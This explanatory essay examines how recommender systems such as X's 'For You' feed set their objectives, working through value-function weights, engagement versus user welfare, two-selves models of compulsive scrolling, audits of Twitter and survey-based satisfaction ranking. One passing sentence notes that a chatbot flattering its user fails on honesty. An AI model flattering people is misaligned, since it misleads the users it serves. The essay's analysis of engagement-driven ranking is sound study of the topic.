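# Can systems trained on user behaviour put integrity above revenue? The design of recommender objectives

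## How a ranking system gets its objective and where revenue enters

A recommender is a system that selects and orders items, such as posts, videos or products, for each person who uses a service. Social media feeds and search rankings are both examples. According to the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023), Amazon ran the first widely known recommender in the late 1990s, Netflix followed in 2000, and social networks adopted the technique only in the 2010s. Recommenders learn mostly from records of behaviour, such as what people clicked on, how long they watched and which posts they answered. The big social networks and search engines get most of their revenue from advertising.

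Many people want ranking systems to hold to some standard other than the operator's income. That standard could be user welfare, meaning how well a service serves a person by that person's own considered judgement, or it could be accuracy, or honesty towards the user. In 1998, Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Lawrence Page, wrote that they expected advertising-funded search engines to favour advertisers over the people searching. Whether a company can build a system that avoids this bias depends on what the system optimises, and companies use the word "objective" for several different things.

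### One post's way into a feed

X, formerly Twitter, publishes much of the code behind its "For You" feed, so outsiders can trace how the feed handles a post. Suppose someone writes a careful explanation of a new tax rule, and a user who does not follow the author opens the app.

The system first gathers candidate posts. X's documentation for its code (X, 2026) says that these include recent posts from accounts the user follows and posts from everyone else. For posts by strangers, a model converts the user's history into a list of numbers, does the same for each post, and retrieves the posts whose numbers most closely match the user's. The tax explanation becomes a candidate if it resembles things this user has engaged with before. Engagement means any action a user takes on an item, such as a click, a like, a comment or time spent viewing. Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts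 the user has already seen and anything from a blocked account. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, an AI-assisted reading of the code that X released in August 2026, the candidate pool holds a few thousand posts.

Next, a larger model makes about sixty predictions about how this user would react to each candidate post, including the probability of a like, reply, repost, mute or report, and the number of seconds the user will spend looking at it. In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan explains that the method essentially relies on how similar users engaged with similar posts.

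A formula called the value function then combines the predictions into one score. X's model scores each candidate separately, so any variety in the feed has to come from later corrections. For instance, a second post by the same author keeps 62.5% of its score, and a post from an account the user does not follow keeps 75%. The system takes the 50 highest-scoring posts, removes spam, gore and similar content, selects 35 to show, and finally inserts advertisements.

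### A value function with three terms

The value function is where a preference for one kind of post over another becomes a number. X's has the usual form, a weighted sum:

score = (weight of a like × probability of a like) + (weight of a repost × probability of a repost) + …

Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported that the August release included the weights. A like counts 0.5, a repost 1 and a reply 5, according to Business Today's *X reveals what makes posts go viral*. The table applies these three weights to the tax explanation and to a provocative claim about the same tax rule. The probabilities are invented and unrealistically high, because users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they see.

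| Action | Weight | Explanation: probability | Explanation: points | Provocation: probability | Provocation: points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Repost | 1 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Reply | 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Score | | | 0.13 | | 0.24 |

The user is three times as likely to like the explanation, but the provocation ranks well above it because people argue with it. If X cut the weight of a reply from 5 to 1, the explanation would score 0.09 and the provocation 0.08, so the order would flip even though the posts and the user were the same.

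Negative terms work the same way. A report has a weight of −234, so if the model predicts a one-in-a-thousand chance that this user will report the provocation, the post's score falls by 0.234 to 0.006. Rare actions need large weights to have a noticeable effect on the score. The weights multiply one viewer's predicted behaviour, not counts of past likes or reports, so some people were wrong to conclude from the −234 that one report cancels 468 likes.

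Machine-learning models now make the predictions in a ranking system, but people still choose the weights. Engineers wrote Facebook's 2010 formula, EdgeRank, entirely by hand, setting rules for how close the user was to the poster, how much each type of item counted and how fast posts aged. By 2018 a trained model predicted the probabilities of likes, comments and reshares, but staff still set the weight of each interaction and kept an adjustment for closeness to the poster. Narayanan interprets this adjustment as a deliberate preference for friends and family, with Facebook giving up some short-term engagement for longer-term satisfaction that the algorithm could not measure. So a company can write a value into the formula that it would have left out if it were pursuing engagement alone.

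### Four things that "the objective" can mean

If people choose the weights, they must do so for a purpose that lies outside the formula. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) gives the clearest account of how companies arrange this. It reports on a day-long workshop with academics and staff from seven large platforms, and distinguishes four levels.

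| Level | How a company uses it | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| Topline objective | Goals for a team or the whole company | Daily active users, revenue, how often users see rule-breaking content |
| Holdback objective | Team goals over 6 to 12 months, measured against users who did not get the new features | Change in impressions, daily active users, quality |
| Launch objective | Tests of one or two weeks that inform the decision to release a feature | Change in clicks, impressions, quality |
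| Value function objective | Terms in the ranking formula | Predicted probability of a click, predicted quality |

An impression is one showing of one item to one user. Quality here means a score for an item that does not depend on who is looking at it, such as a score for spam or informativeness. A holdout is a group of users who do not get new features. Twitter began a long-running holdout in 2016 by leaving a group of users on a chronological feed.

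Companies need holdouts because a short test can miss much of an effect. In one Facebook experiment with a partly chronological feed, time spent had fallen by 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. A short test can also lead to the wrong conclusion. In 2012, YouTube stopped maximising clicks and began to maximise a mix of clicks and watch time. Clicks dropped at first, so a launch test judged on clicks alone would have counted against the change, but retention (how reliably users return to a service over weeks or months) rose in the long run.

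Retention is usually closer than engagement to what the company wants, but it is a poor guide for choosing the next post. A user's return next month results from thousands of small choices, and no one can say how much any single post contributed. Engagement provides feedback on every post within seconds, so the system uses it as a proxy, a measurable substitute for a quantity it cannot measure directly.

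There is also no agreed method for finding the weights that would maximise retention. Cunningham and colleagues explain that experiments give trustworthy answers, but each has to be large and long, so a company can try only a few of the possible combinations of weights. Records of ordinary use give more precise estimates, but differences between heavy and light users distort them. Practitioners therefore rely partly on experience, which suggests that effortful actions, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, matter more for retention than quick ones.

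The claim that a platform maximises engagement, or that it puts users first, can therefore be true of its value function but false of the company's goals.

### Where revenue enters

In the four-level table, revenue appears only in the top row, and the measures below it are impressions, active users and clicks. Chris Wiggins, chief data scientist at The New York Times, wrote in a 2018 column for the Columbia Data Science Institute that a company sets a goal for revenue or profit, and product managers convert it into goals such as monthly active users, time spent or the probability of a click. The conversion is straightforward for an advertising business, because longer visits have room for more advertisements and users who return will see more of them.

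Stray, Halevy and colleagues (2023), in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems*, point out that even services funded by advertising often use one recommender for content and another for ads, each with its own objective. Online shopping services are the most advanced at optimising directly for revenue or profit, where a recommendation can end in a sale. Subscription services have to keep their subscribers, so their commercial goal is retention.

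Revenue directly affects the order of posts in at least one place. After X has ranked a feed, its advertising module separates brand-safe posts from the rest and can move users' posts so that each ad appears next to suitable ones. But most of the commercial influence comes earlier, through the choice of what to predict and how much weight each prediction gets. A rule banning revenue terms from the value function would change little on a feed like X's, because its published formula consists of predicted user actions.

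X changed its predictions again in October 2026. Its owner, Elon Musk, announced a ranking model that better predicts how long a user will view a post, and a retrieval model trained to find posts that people read to the end. The formula already counted viewing time. In the August code, each predicted second was worth 0.004, so a predicted minute added 0.24, as much as the provocation's entire score in the example above, before any rescaling by the model. Musk published the news with a chart of rising user time on the site. Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk just changed X's algorithm* inferred a commercial motive, since X has more chances to show people advertising the longer they stay. As IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* observed, the announcement does not establish that revenue was the reason, and X had not disclosed how far the rollout had gone or how much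 the new models would count.

The change could well help the tax explanation, which takes a while to read, and could equally help a drawn-out rumour. Reading time is arguably a better sign of interest than a like, but it doesn't show whether the post is true.

### Two meanings of integrity

The industry uses the word "integrity" in a narrower sense than the everyday one. Stray and colleagues define it as identifying and moderating content that violates a platform's policies on obscenity, copyright, crime or misinformation. The industry also uses the term for efforts to reduce deceptive or low-quality material that breaks no rule, such as clickbait.

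A system as a whole has epistemic integrity when it helps people form accurate beliefs and does not mislead them. This overlaps with platform integrity work when a platform acts against falsehoods, but either can easily occur without the other. Taking down a pirated film is integrity work, but it has no bearing on what anyone believes about the world. A feed of only permitted and truthful posts could still mislead a user by showing every local burglary and never the falling burglary rate. A chatbot that flatters its user can also fail on honesty, even though there is no third party's post to remove.

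Integrity work can also be profitable. Cunningham and colleagues report that most platforms give quality scores substantial weight in ranking, and that workshop participants generally believed many of these scores raise long-term retention. They add that platforms also care about quality because of ethical conviction and demands from advertisers, regulators and app stores. A company interested only in money might therefore give quality a positive weight, so finding such a weight in the code does not show that the company values anything above revenue.

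### A larger weight, or a limit

The phrase "a higher standard than revenue" can mean two things, and the tax example shows the difference. Suppose X had a reliable accuracy score between 0 and 1, and the explanation scored 0.9 and the provocation 0.3. If X added accuracy to the value function with a weight of 0.2, the explanation would total 0.31 and the provocation 0.30, so the accurate post would rank higher.

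It would win narrowly, and only with the current weights. Under these weights, a loss of 0.1 in accuracy lowers a post's score by the same amount that an extra 0.4 percentage points in the probability of a reply raises it. If the provocation's author sharpened it until that probability rose from 4% to 6%, its score would rise to 0.40 and it would rank first again. X could raise the accuracy weight in response, but at any finite weight some gain in engagement would still offset some loss of accuracy.

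X could instead set a limit, so that no post with an accuracy score below 0.5 ranks above one that scores 0.5 or higher, whatever the predictions for replies or viewing time. The provocation could then attract any number of replies without passing the explanation. The strictest version is strict priority, an ordering of goals in which no gain on the lower goal can make up for a loss on the higher one. Milder versions allow a limited loss on the higher goal.

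The same choice comes up at all four levels. Engineers can write a limit into the value function, and managers can remove it after a two-week launch test shows fewer impressions. Accuracy or user welfare would stand above revenue in the stronger sense only if the company kept the limit even after a year-long holdout showed that the company was losing users and money because of it.

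## Why clicks and viewing time do not show what people value

Even if a company put user welfare above revenue at every level, its engineers would have to work out which posts serve a user well, mostly from what she clicked, watched and answered. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) argue that such a company could still go badly wrong. They deliberately leave profit out of their analysis. The platform they imagine aims only to make its users happy, and it fails because it treats what people do as evidence of what they want.

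Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from behaviour, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Kleinberg and colleagues compare the platform to a party host who notices that a guest has emptied a bowl of potato chips, and refills it. The guest may have loved the chips or may have been hoping that someone would take the bowl away, and the empty bowl looks the same in both cases. An outsider who built a browser extension to re-order a feed for the user's benefit would face the same difficulty, because they too would have only the user's behaviour to go on.

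### Two selves and one session

In the model, a user goes through a stream of items one at a time, and two selves share control of her. The impulsive self reacts at once, and if an item appeals to it, she moves on to the next item without considering whether to stop. The reflective self plans ahead. It decides whether to open the app at all, and whether to leave whenever the impulsive self is not hooked. Kleinberg and colleagues count only the reflective self's gains as the user's utility, which depends on four quantities:

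- p is the probability that an item hooks the impulsive self, so that the user takes "one more item" automatically. The authors call this moreishness.
- q is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. A high q means that interest lasts a long time.
- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while interest lasts.
- W is the value of whatever else the user could do in the time that one item takes.

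A session then has two phases. While her interest lasts, the user gains v − W from each item, and this goes on for 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that she has had enough, but she cannot leave until an item fails to hook the impulsive self. This overrun lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. Each of them costs her W, because she gets nothing from it and gives up something else. Adding the phases together gives:

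utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The reflective self foresees all of this, so the user stays away if a visit would have negative utility. In the table, W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.9, and the platform makes its content steadily more moreish.

| p | Items she wanted | Extra items | Session length | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1 | 11 | 4 |
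| 0.8 | 10 | 4 | 14 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 5 | 15 | 0 |
| Above 5/6 | She does not visit | – | 0 | 0 |

If a platform measures only session length, the rise from 10 items to 15 will look like steady improvement. Session length always rises with p as long as the user keeps coming, so the longest session she will accept is the one at which her utility reaches zero. If the platform goes past that point, its most engaged user suddenly quits, with no warning in her earlier session lengths.

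Longer sessions can also mean that the user is better off. If the platform had kept p at 0 and raised q from 0.9 to about 0.93 by finding material that held her interest for longer, her sessions would also have grown to 14 items, but her utility would have been 7 instead of 1.

Moreishness is not always harmful, either. Suppose that gripping items also tend to be somewhat better, so that v = 1.5 + 0.4p. Utility then rises from 5 to 6 as p goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls, reaching zero near p = 0.9. A platform that maximises session length will raise p to 0.9.

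Engagement can mislead even when the impulsive self plays no part. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. With p = 0, v = 1.2 and q = 0.95, the user watches 20 items for a utility of 4, twice the viewing in the table's top row for less benefit. They prove that, in their model, whenever the most engaging content is not the best for the user, it is either more moreish or holds her interest longer while giving less value per item. If a service has little moreish content and its items are all about equally valuable, maximising engagement comes close to maximising utility.

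### What Twitter's users said they wanted

The model shows that people's behaviour can differ from their considered preferences, but it contains no data on whether it does. The best direct test is *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025), an audit of Twitter. The researchers recruited 806 American users in February 2023. For each person, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, and they also gathered the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said for each one whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

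The comparison with the chronological feed matters because a user who follows angry people might see many angry posts even without ranking. The table gives the difference between the two feeds in standard deviations, a measure of how much tweets in the chronological feed vary.

| Outcome, as judged by readers | Ranked feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed, all tweets | +0.47 |
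| Anger expressed, political tweets | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, all tweets | +0.06 |
| Reader wants tweets like this, political tweets | −0.18 |

The bottom two rows matter most here. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the service with the ranked feed than with the chronological one. But participants preferred the ranked tweets only slightly overall, and they wanted the ranked political tweets less than the chronological ones. If time spent were a good measure of what people want, they should have clearly preferred the ranked tweets.

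Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed ranked by stated preference. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1, 0 or −1 according to whether the person wanted tweets like it, and kept the top ten. Compared with Twitter's ranking, this feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety, more happiness and less partisanship. But nearly all the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the other political side. The feed contained less hostility towards the reader's own side, but about as much towards the reader's opponents. Ranking by stated preference may therefore show people more of what they already agree with. A variant that broke ties between equally wanted tweets by favouring those with less hostility towards the other side avoided this and greatly reduced hostile content.

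The simulation selected from only about twenty tweets, half of which Twitter had picked for engagement, so a platform with millions of posts might find more civil posts from the other side. The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general. The audit captured each feed at a single moment.

### Reacting and choosing

*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain which behaviour misleads a ranking system. The researchers had a language model label posts for 19 basic human values, such as tradition and caring, and compared the results with the values that 715 American users of X professed. Users' choices of whom to follow reflected their values, with posts from followed accounts matching them at 0.30 on a scale from −1 to 1. But the values that X's algorithm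 promoted from among those posts ran against users' own, at −0.15.

The researchers made the same comparison for the posts that users acted on.

| Action | Match with Democrats' values | Match with Republicans' values |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Like | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reply | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People may reply to a post to object to it, and X weights replies heavily. Epstein and colleagues cite code X published in 2023, in which a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. In the August 2026 formula, a predicted reply counts ten times as much as a predicted like. The researchers suggest a loop in which users argue with posts they dislike and the system learns to show them more of those posts. They have not tested this causally, and their data on users' own actions cover only 961 actions by 149 people. In a replication, the algorithm's choices again conflicted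 with Democrats' values (−0.20) but very slightly matched Republicans' values (0.04).

Lerman (2026), in *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms*, gives a more general explanation. Fast emotional reactions are more frequent than considered judgements and vary less from person to person, so they are easier to predict. A system trained to predict behaviour will therefore learn reactions best, and collecting more behavioural data will not correct the bias. Lerman's framework is theoretical and includes no new experiment. The figures for likes and reposts suggest that the framework is too pessimistic about behaviour in general, because some of the actions platforms already record do reflect people's values. A platform could probably get closer to what its users value just by giving replies less weight.

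### Are choices better evidence than words?

Many economists would object that choices are the best evidence available. What people say they want may not predict what they do, and they may tell researchers what they think the researchers want to hear. In *Recommendation and Temptation*, Anwar, Dhillon and Schoenebeck (2024) give an example of the first problem from their own experience. When Netflix still posted DVDs, one of them chose the nearly four-hour film *Lawrence of Arabia* as a first order and returned it unwatched four months later.

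People's statements about themselves contain information that behavioural records lack. *You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) used data from MovieLens, a film-rating site that asked members how they expected to rate films they had not seen. Members later watched and rated 551 of these films. Their forecasts correlated at 0.69 with their eventual ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's own predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for recommenders that the researchers trained on up to 33 million ratings. The algorithms did as well or better on old films with many ratings, and members ignored 98.8% of the requests for forecasts. Because the study tested predictions of ratings, it cannot settle whether ratings or choices are the better guide to welfare, but it is evidence against dismissing what people say as noise.

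Anwar and colleagues propose using both choices and ratings. In their model, every item has some lasting worth to the user and some immediate pull, and both affect her choices and ratings. Suppose a documentary has a worth of 9 and a pull of 2, and a gossip clip has a worth of 3 and a pull of 8. If worth counts for 40% and pull for 60% when she chooses, the clip scores 6.0 and the documentary 4.8, so she picks the clip. If worth counts for 80% when she rates the items afterwards, the documentary scores 7.6 and the clip 4.0. Her choices alone would suggest that she prefers gossip. With her ratings as well, a platform can begin to separate worth from pull, provided that people give worth more weight when they rate than when they choose, as Anwar and colleagues assume.

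They do not conclude that a platform should recommend only the worthiest items. The user may ignore those items, like the unwatched DVD, and go to something more tempting elsewhere. It may be best to recommend nothing to a student who is putting off revision.

Kleinberg and colleagues adopt the reflective self's point of view without explaining why it should have the final say. Brown (2026), in *Recommended Selves*, gives a reason, drawing on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's distinction between desires we merely have and desires we endorse on reflection. Brown imagines a lawyer who chose her career to please her parents and wishes she were a painter. An observer who saw her go to work every day and inferred that she wants to be a lawyer would miss what matters most to her. The argument is convincing for someone who keeps scrolling at 2 a.m. while wishing to stop, but it does not show that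 reflective wishes are good for anyone else or that they favour accuracy. Milli and colleagues' participants, for example, were reflecting when they chose feeds with fewer opponents in them.

### Does retention solve the problem?

Another reply is that although clicks mislead, people eventually leave a service that wastes their time, so a company that optimises for retention should end up serving them well. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) gives the best theoretical support for this idea. In its model, ranking by engagement can leave users much worse off. But a platform that gives the distant future almost as much weight as today can come close to maximising both engagement and utility, without measuring utility. It does so by placing risky items that a user might love among the popular ones.

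The two-selves model is less encouraging about retention. In the worked example, the user never misses a visit while her utility falls from 5 to 0, so retention stays perfect until she quits. The company can infer from retention that a visit is at least as good as her alternatives, but not how much better. This standard is very low when the alternatives are poor. If W were 0.5 instead of 1, she would keep coming until p reached about 0.95, with 20 unwanted items in a session of 30.

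People may also return for reasons other than satisfaction. *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems* (2024) lists habit, compulsion and a lack of alternatives, citing earlier research. *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement* (2024) gives an invented example in which a healthy user opens an app on 60% of days and an addicted user on 90%. A company that maximised daily visits would prefer the addicted user. Similar commercial reasoning appears in applied research. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) reports severe addiction patterns in large-scale user data. It proposes a simulator to help reduce them, but adds that platforms could also use it to schedule videos so that adults keep returning without burning out.

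Some industry data suggest that optimising for retention would not discourage long sessions. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that users came back about 2.7 hours sooner, at the median, after sessions of more than 20 minutes than after shorter ones. Keen users probably have longer sessions and return sooner anyway, so this does not show that long sessions cause people to return sooner. The same analysis found that saving items and exploring them in depth predicted retention better than rapid browsing did. Optimising for retention may therefore make a company rely less on the shallowest signals but still leave it unable to distinguish satisfied users from compulsive ones.

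The Twitter audit gives another reason for doubt. Milli and colleagues predicted that the ranked feed would make readers happier and less angry, because platforms test their rankings for retention and happy users should come back. Readers did feel slightly happier, but they also felt angrier, sadder and more anxious. Companies' own experiments, covered in a later section, are better evidence on when quality and retention rise together.

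### Telling good engagement from bad

The two-selves model is deliberately simple. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that all items in a session come from the same distribution, whereas real feeds adjust as the user scrolls. They also hold the user's tastes fixed, which leaves out habit formation and systems that change what people want. Most importantly, they assume that the user can accurately predict how much a visit will benefit her. Someone who underestimates p will keep opening the app even when each session leaves her worse off, so real users' utility can fall below zero.

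In the model, a company needs to know more than session length. One useful measure is the gap between the time people meant to spend and the time they spent, which equals the overrun, p/(1 − p). *Before You Scroll Again* (Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure from 21 people, mostly undergraduates, over a week and 1,445 social media sessions. Regret after a session correlated at 0.48 with the feeling of having stayed longer than intended, but at only 0.20 with the session's actual length. Participants reported regret and overrun in the same short survey, so one answer may have influenced the other. Even so, the result is consistent with the model, in which the unwanted part of a session causes the harm. However, a company should not simply minimise regret, because regret would also fall to zero if nobody opened the app.

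The number of visitors is also informative when a company considers it alongside session length. Suppose a second user has an alternative worth 1.2 instead of 1. A visit is worth 1.8 to her at p = 0.5 but −1.8 at p = 0.8, so she leaves when p rises to 0.8. The average session of those who remain grows from 11 items to 14. Longer sessions among fewer users are a warning sign, and a company that tracks only average session length will miss it.

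Changes to an app's design can also serve as tests. A suggested break gives users a chance to reflect, so if many leave at that point, they probably had not wanted to continue. Autoplay makes it easier to keep watching without reflecting. If switching it on increases the viewing of celebrity gossip far more than the viewing of science videos, gossip is probably more moreish. Companies can also survey users, though they get far fewer answers than clicks.

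## Measuring user welfare

Surveying users is the most direct way to learn what their behaviour doesn't show. In an item-level survey, a company asks a user about one item, such as whether a video was worth their time. Fortune (2019) reported that YouTube changed its recommender in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction", which it gauged partly by surveying viewers. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe were already using item-level surveys. A company can ask about only a tiny share of the items it shows, so it needs a model to predict users' answers about the rest.

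### From an answer to a ranking score

A company begins by asking a random sample of users about individual items. YouTube explained in 2021 that it asked viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and then say why. YouTube counts time spent on a video as "valued watchtime" only if the viewer gives it four or five stars. Facebook has asked users whether a post was "worth your time". A small group of heavy users often produces most of the likes and comments, but a random survey can also reach people who scroll past without reacting.

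When a survey appears affects who can answer it. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a survey that Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, shows only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of a video. People who skip a bad video at once never see the survey, so it probably overstates satisfaction. In *Retentive Relevance*, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues avoided this problem at Meta by showing surveys at random, whether or not the user had skipped the video.

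Next, the company corrects for differences in who responds to the survey. Suppose heavy users are half the audience but give 80% of the answers, and 70% of them are satisfied compared with 40% of light users. Satisfaction is 64% in the raw answers, but 55% once each group is weighted by its share of the audience. Weighting works only for traits the company knows about, so it would not help if annoyed users of every kind tended to close the survey.

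A model then learns to predict the answers. For example, Meta asks users in randomly chosen sessions of Reels, Facebook's short videos, to rate from 1 to 5 how well a video matches their interests, and reduces each answer to one of two categories (Meta, 2026). A small model learns to predict the category from the main ranking model's predictions and from features of the user and the video. The system therefore learns which patterns of behaviour go with satisfaction, but it still relies on behaviour to predict satisfaction.

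Finally, engineers add the prediction to the value function. In Bakhshi and colleagues' formula, an item gets a fixed bonus, α, if the predicted probability of a favourable answer is above 0.76. If the probability is below 0.38, the item loses β × (0.38 − probability). Anything in between keeps its old score.

Under X's weights, the careful post about a tax rule scored 0.13 and the provocative post scored 0.24. Suppose X added this formula with α = 0.1 and β = 0.5, and predicted a 0.80 probability of a favourable answer for the careful post and 0.20 for the provocative one. The careful post's score would rise to 0.23 and the provocative post's would fall to 0.15, so the careful post would now rank higher.

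### How accurate the predictions are

Survey answers are scarce. Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and users click on fewer than 2% of those prompts, so it gets less than one answer per 10,000 views. If engineers trained a single model on all the data, the behavioural records would outweigh the answers. Li and colleagues therefore reserve for the answers a small set of parameters that the behavioural data cannot change. They then train the main ranker to put videos that satisfied a user above videos that did not.

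One platform told Cunningham and colleagues that its predictions typically correlated at about 0.2 with users' answers. Such predictions account for only 4% of the variation in answers, so the company learns little about whether a particular person will like a particular video. The predictions are more useful over many choices. If predictions and answers both follow a bell curve and the company shows only the 10% of items with the highest predictions, users' answers about those items will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure would be 0.88.

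Meta's newer figures use a different measure. Before it had the survey model, Meta inferred interests with rules of thumb. When those rules marked a video as a match, users agreed only 48.3% of the time. The survey model raised this to 63.2%, so by users' own account more than a third of the videos it picks out are still poor matches. The model also found 66.1% of the videos that did match, up from 45.4%.

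A model loses some information whenever it uses answers about one item to predict answers about another. In the MovieLens data, Chen and colleagues found that members' earlier guesses about other films could not replace a guess about the film in question. Members' own guesses were much more accurate than MovieLens's predictions near the top of the ranking, where a recommender has to choose among plausible items. For pairs of films in a member's top hundred, MovieLens correctly predicted which one the member would rate higher 56% of the time, while members' own guesses were right 70% of the time.

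### Choosing the question

Small changes in survey wording can change the results. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes the user angry and asking whether it would make people angry. On five-point scales, users mostly choose four or five. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so the answers barely distinguish good posts from excellent ones. YouTube addressed this in one survey by offering mostly superlatives, from "not good" and "good" up to "absolutely outstanding".

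Bakhshi and colleagues compared three questions in 18 countries, collecting about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They checked whether the answers helped a model predict who would come back to watch videos the next day.

| Question added to the model (shortened) | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Was this video worth your time? | 78.0% |
| How far does this video match your interests? | 78.2% |
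| How likely are you to return for more posts like this? | 83.0% |

The researchers conclude that the question about returning is the best of the three, and it is clearly the best at predicting retention. But compulsive users return too, so if a company keeps only the questions that predict return, its surveys will become another measure of retention. A measure of welfare should capture something that next-day return does not, and "worth your time" may do so.

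A company can also choose a question because of the answers it produces. Cunningham and colleagues point out that staff can experiment with wording until they find an innocuous question that justifies a controversial demotion. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation.

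Users usually answer these questions during a video or just after it, however the questions are worded. Li and colleagues want to capture this immediate experience, but a person's considered judgement the next morning may be different. Questions about single items also don't measure the session as a whole. Someone could rate each of thirty one-minute videos as worth the time and still regret spending half an hour on them.

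These questions also don't directly compare the video with what the user could have done instead. Uğurel and Yabe (2026), in *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, build that comparison into a system that recommends places to visit. Suppose a user values a restaurant across town at 10 and the trip there at −7, and a nearby café at 6 and the trip there at −1. The restaurant would leave her 3 better off than staying at home, and the café 5. A rule that allows an expected regret of at most 1 would reject the restaurant, and if no option passes, the system recommends nothing. Uğurel and Yabe test such rules on simulated travellers because nobody can observe what a real user would have experienced without the recommendation. Designers of a video feed would face the same problem, and would also have to estimate what the user's evening was worth.

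### What survey-based ranking has changed

Much of the older evidence comes from internal Facebook documents. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. A 2022 analysis covered a model that predicts dislikes from light negative feedback, such as clicks on the X in the corner of a post. Users give negative reactions only about 0.5% as often as positive ones, yet the model raised "worth your time" ratings by 3.3%. It also raised ratings of whether posts help people understand political issues by 3.9% and reduced the prevalence of viral inflammatory content by 8–10%.

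In 2024, Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that ranking by survey answers improves retention, although several platforms had told them that at least one of their survey models correlated with retention. Companies have since published results from live tests.

| Test | Favourable answers | Unfavourable answers | Use of the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta: match with interests, over 10 million users | +5.4% | −6.84% | Engagement +5.2% |
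| Kuaishou: satisfaction, first setting, 7 days | +0.93% | −0.65% | Watch time +0.56% |
| Kuaishou: satisfaction, second setting, 7 days | +0.53% | −1.13% | Watch time +0.46% |

In Bakhshi and colleagues' 14-day test of the question about returning, sessions per user rose by only 0.03%, while clicks on "not interested" fell by 2.6%.

Satisfaction and use rose together in these tests, so the companies did not have to choose between them. Companies have good reason to publish such successes, and the results do not show what they would do if a more satisfying feed reduced use. In the tests in the table, the companies also used the same question to train the model and to judge it, so the ratings could improve without any change in what users would think on reflection.

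YouTube still uses satisfaction surveys, which its help page lists among the signals its recommendation system uses. The company states that one of its algorithm's two goals is to "maximize long-term viewer satisfaction". In a September 2026 interview reported by PPC Land, the YouTube director Todd Beaupré said that no single metric is a good indicator of value and that the weight of each signal varies by person and moment. He did not say how much the surveys count.

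### Why well-being rarely moves

A company could instead ask people about their lives as a whole. Platforms run surveys about overall experience, satisfaction and well-being, and changes in ranking can affect the narrower measures. In 2020, for example, Instagram found that recent product changes had made the bullying users reported less severe, though no less common. One platform told the workshop that it could reduce unwanted contact between strangers and teenagers, but that raising general well-being was much harder.

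Ranking changes typically move broad outcomes, such as well-being and political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. A shift of 0.05 would take a person from the 50th percentile to the 52nd. An experiment would need about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that shift, and about 157,000 to detect a shift of 0.01. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about its "meaningful social interactions" ranking change and found no difference in general well-being between those who had the change and those kept off it for six months. When Instagram hid like counts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but well-being did not measurably change.

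General well-being is a poor objective for launch decisions because a two-week test would almost never detect a change in it. Like retention, it is also a poor guide for choosing which post to show next.

These results do not show that feeds have no effect on well-being. In a typical experiment, the company changes one person's feed while their friends and the people who make the content continue as before, so it misses any effect that depends on everyone changing together. Averages can also hide large effects on a few people, since a 1% change overall could be a 10% change for one user in ten, so some researchers focus on the people most at risk. One study described a change to YouTube's recommender that would reduce the amount of unhealthy content seen by the 5% of users most exposed to it.

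### Letting users set the objective

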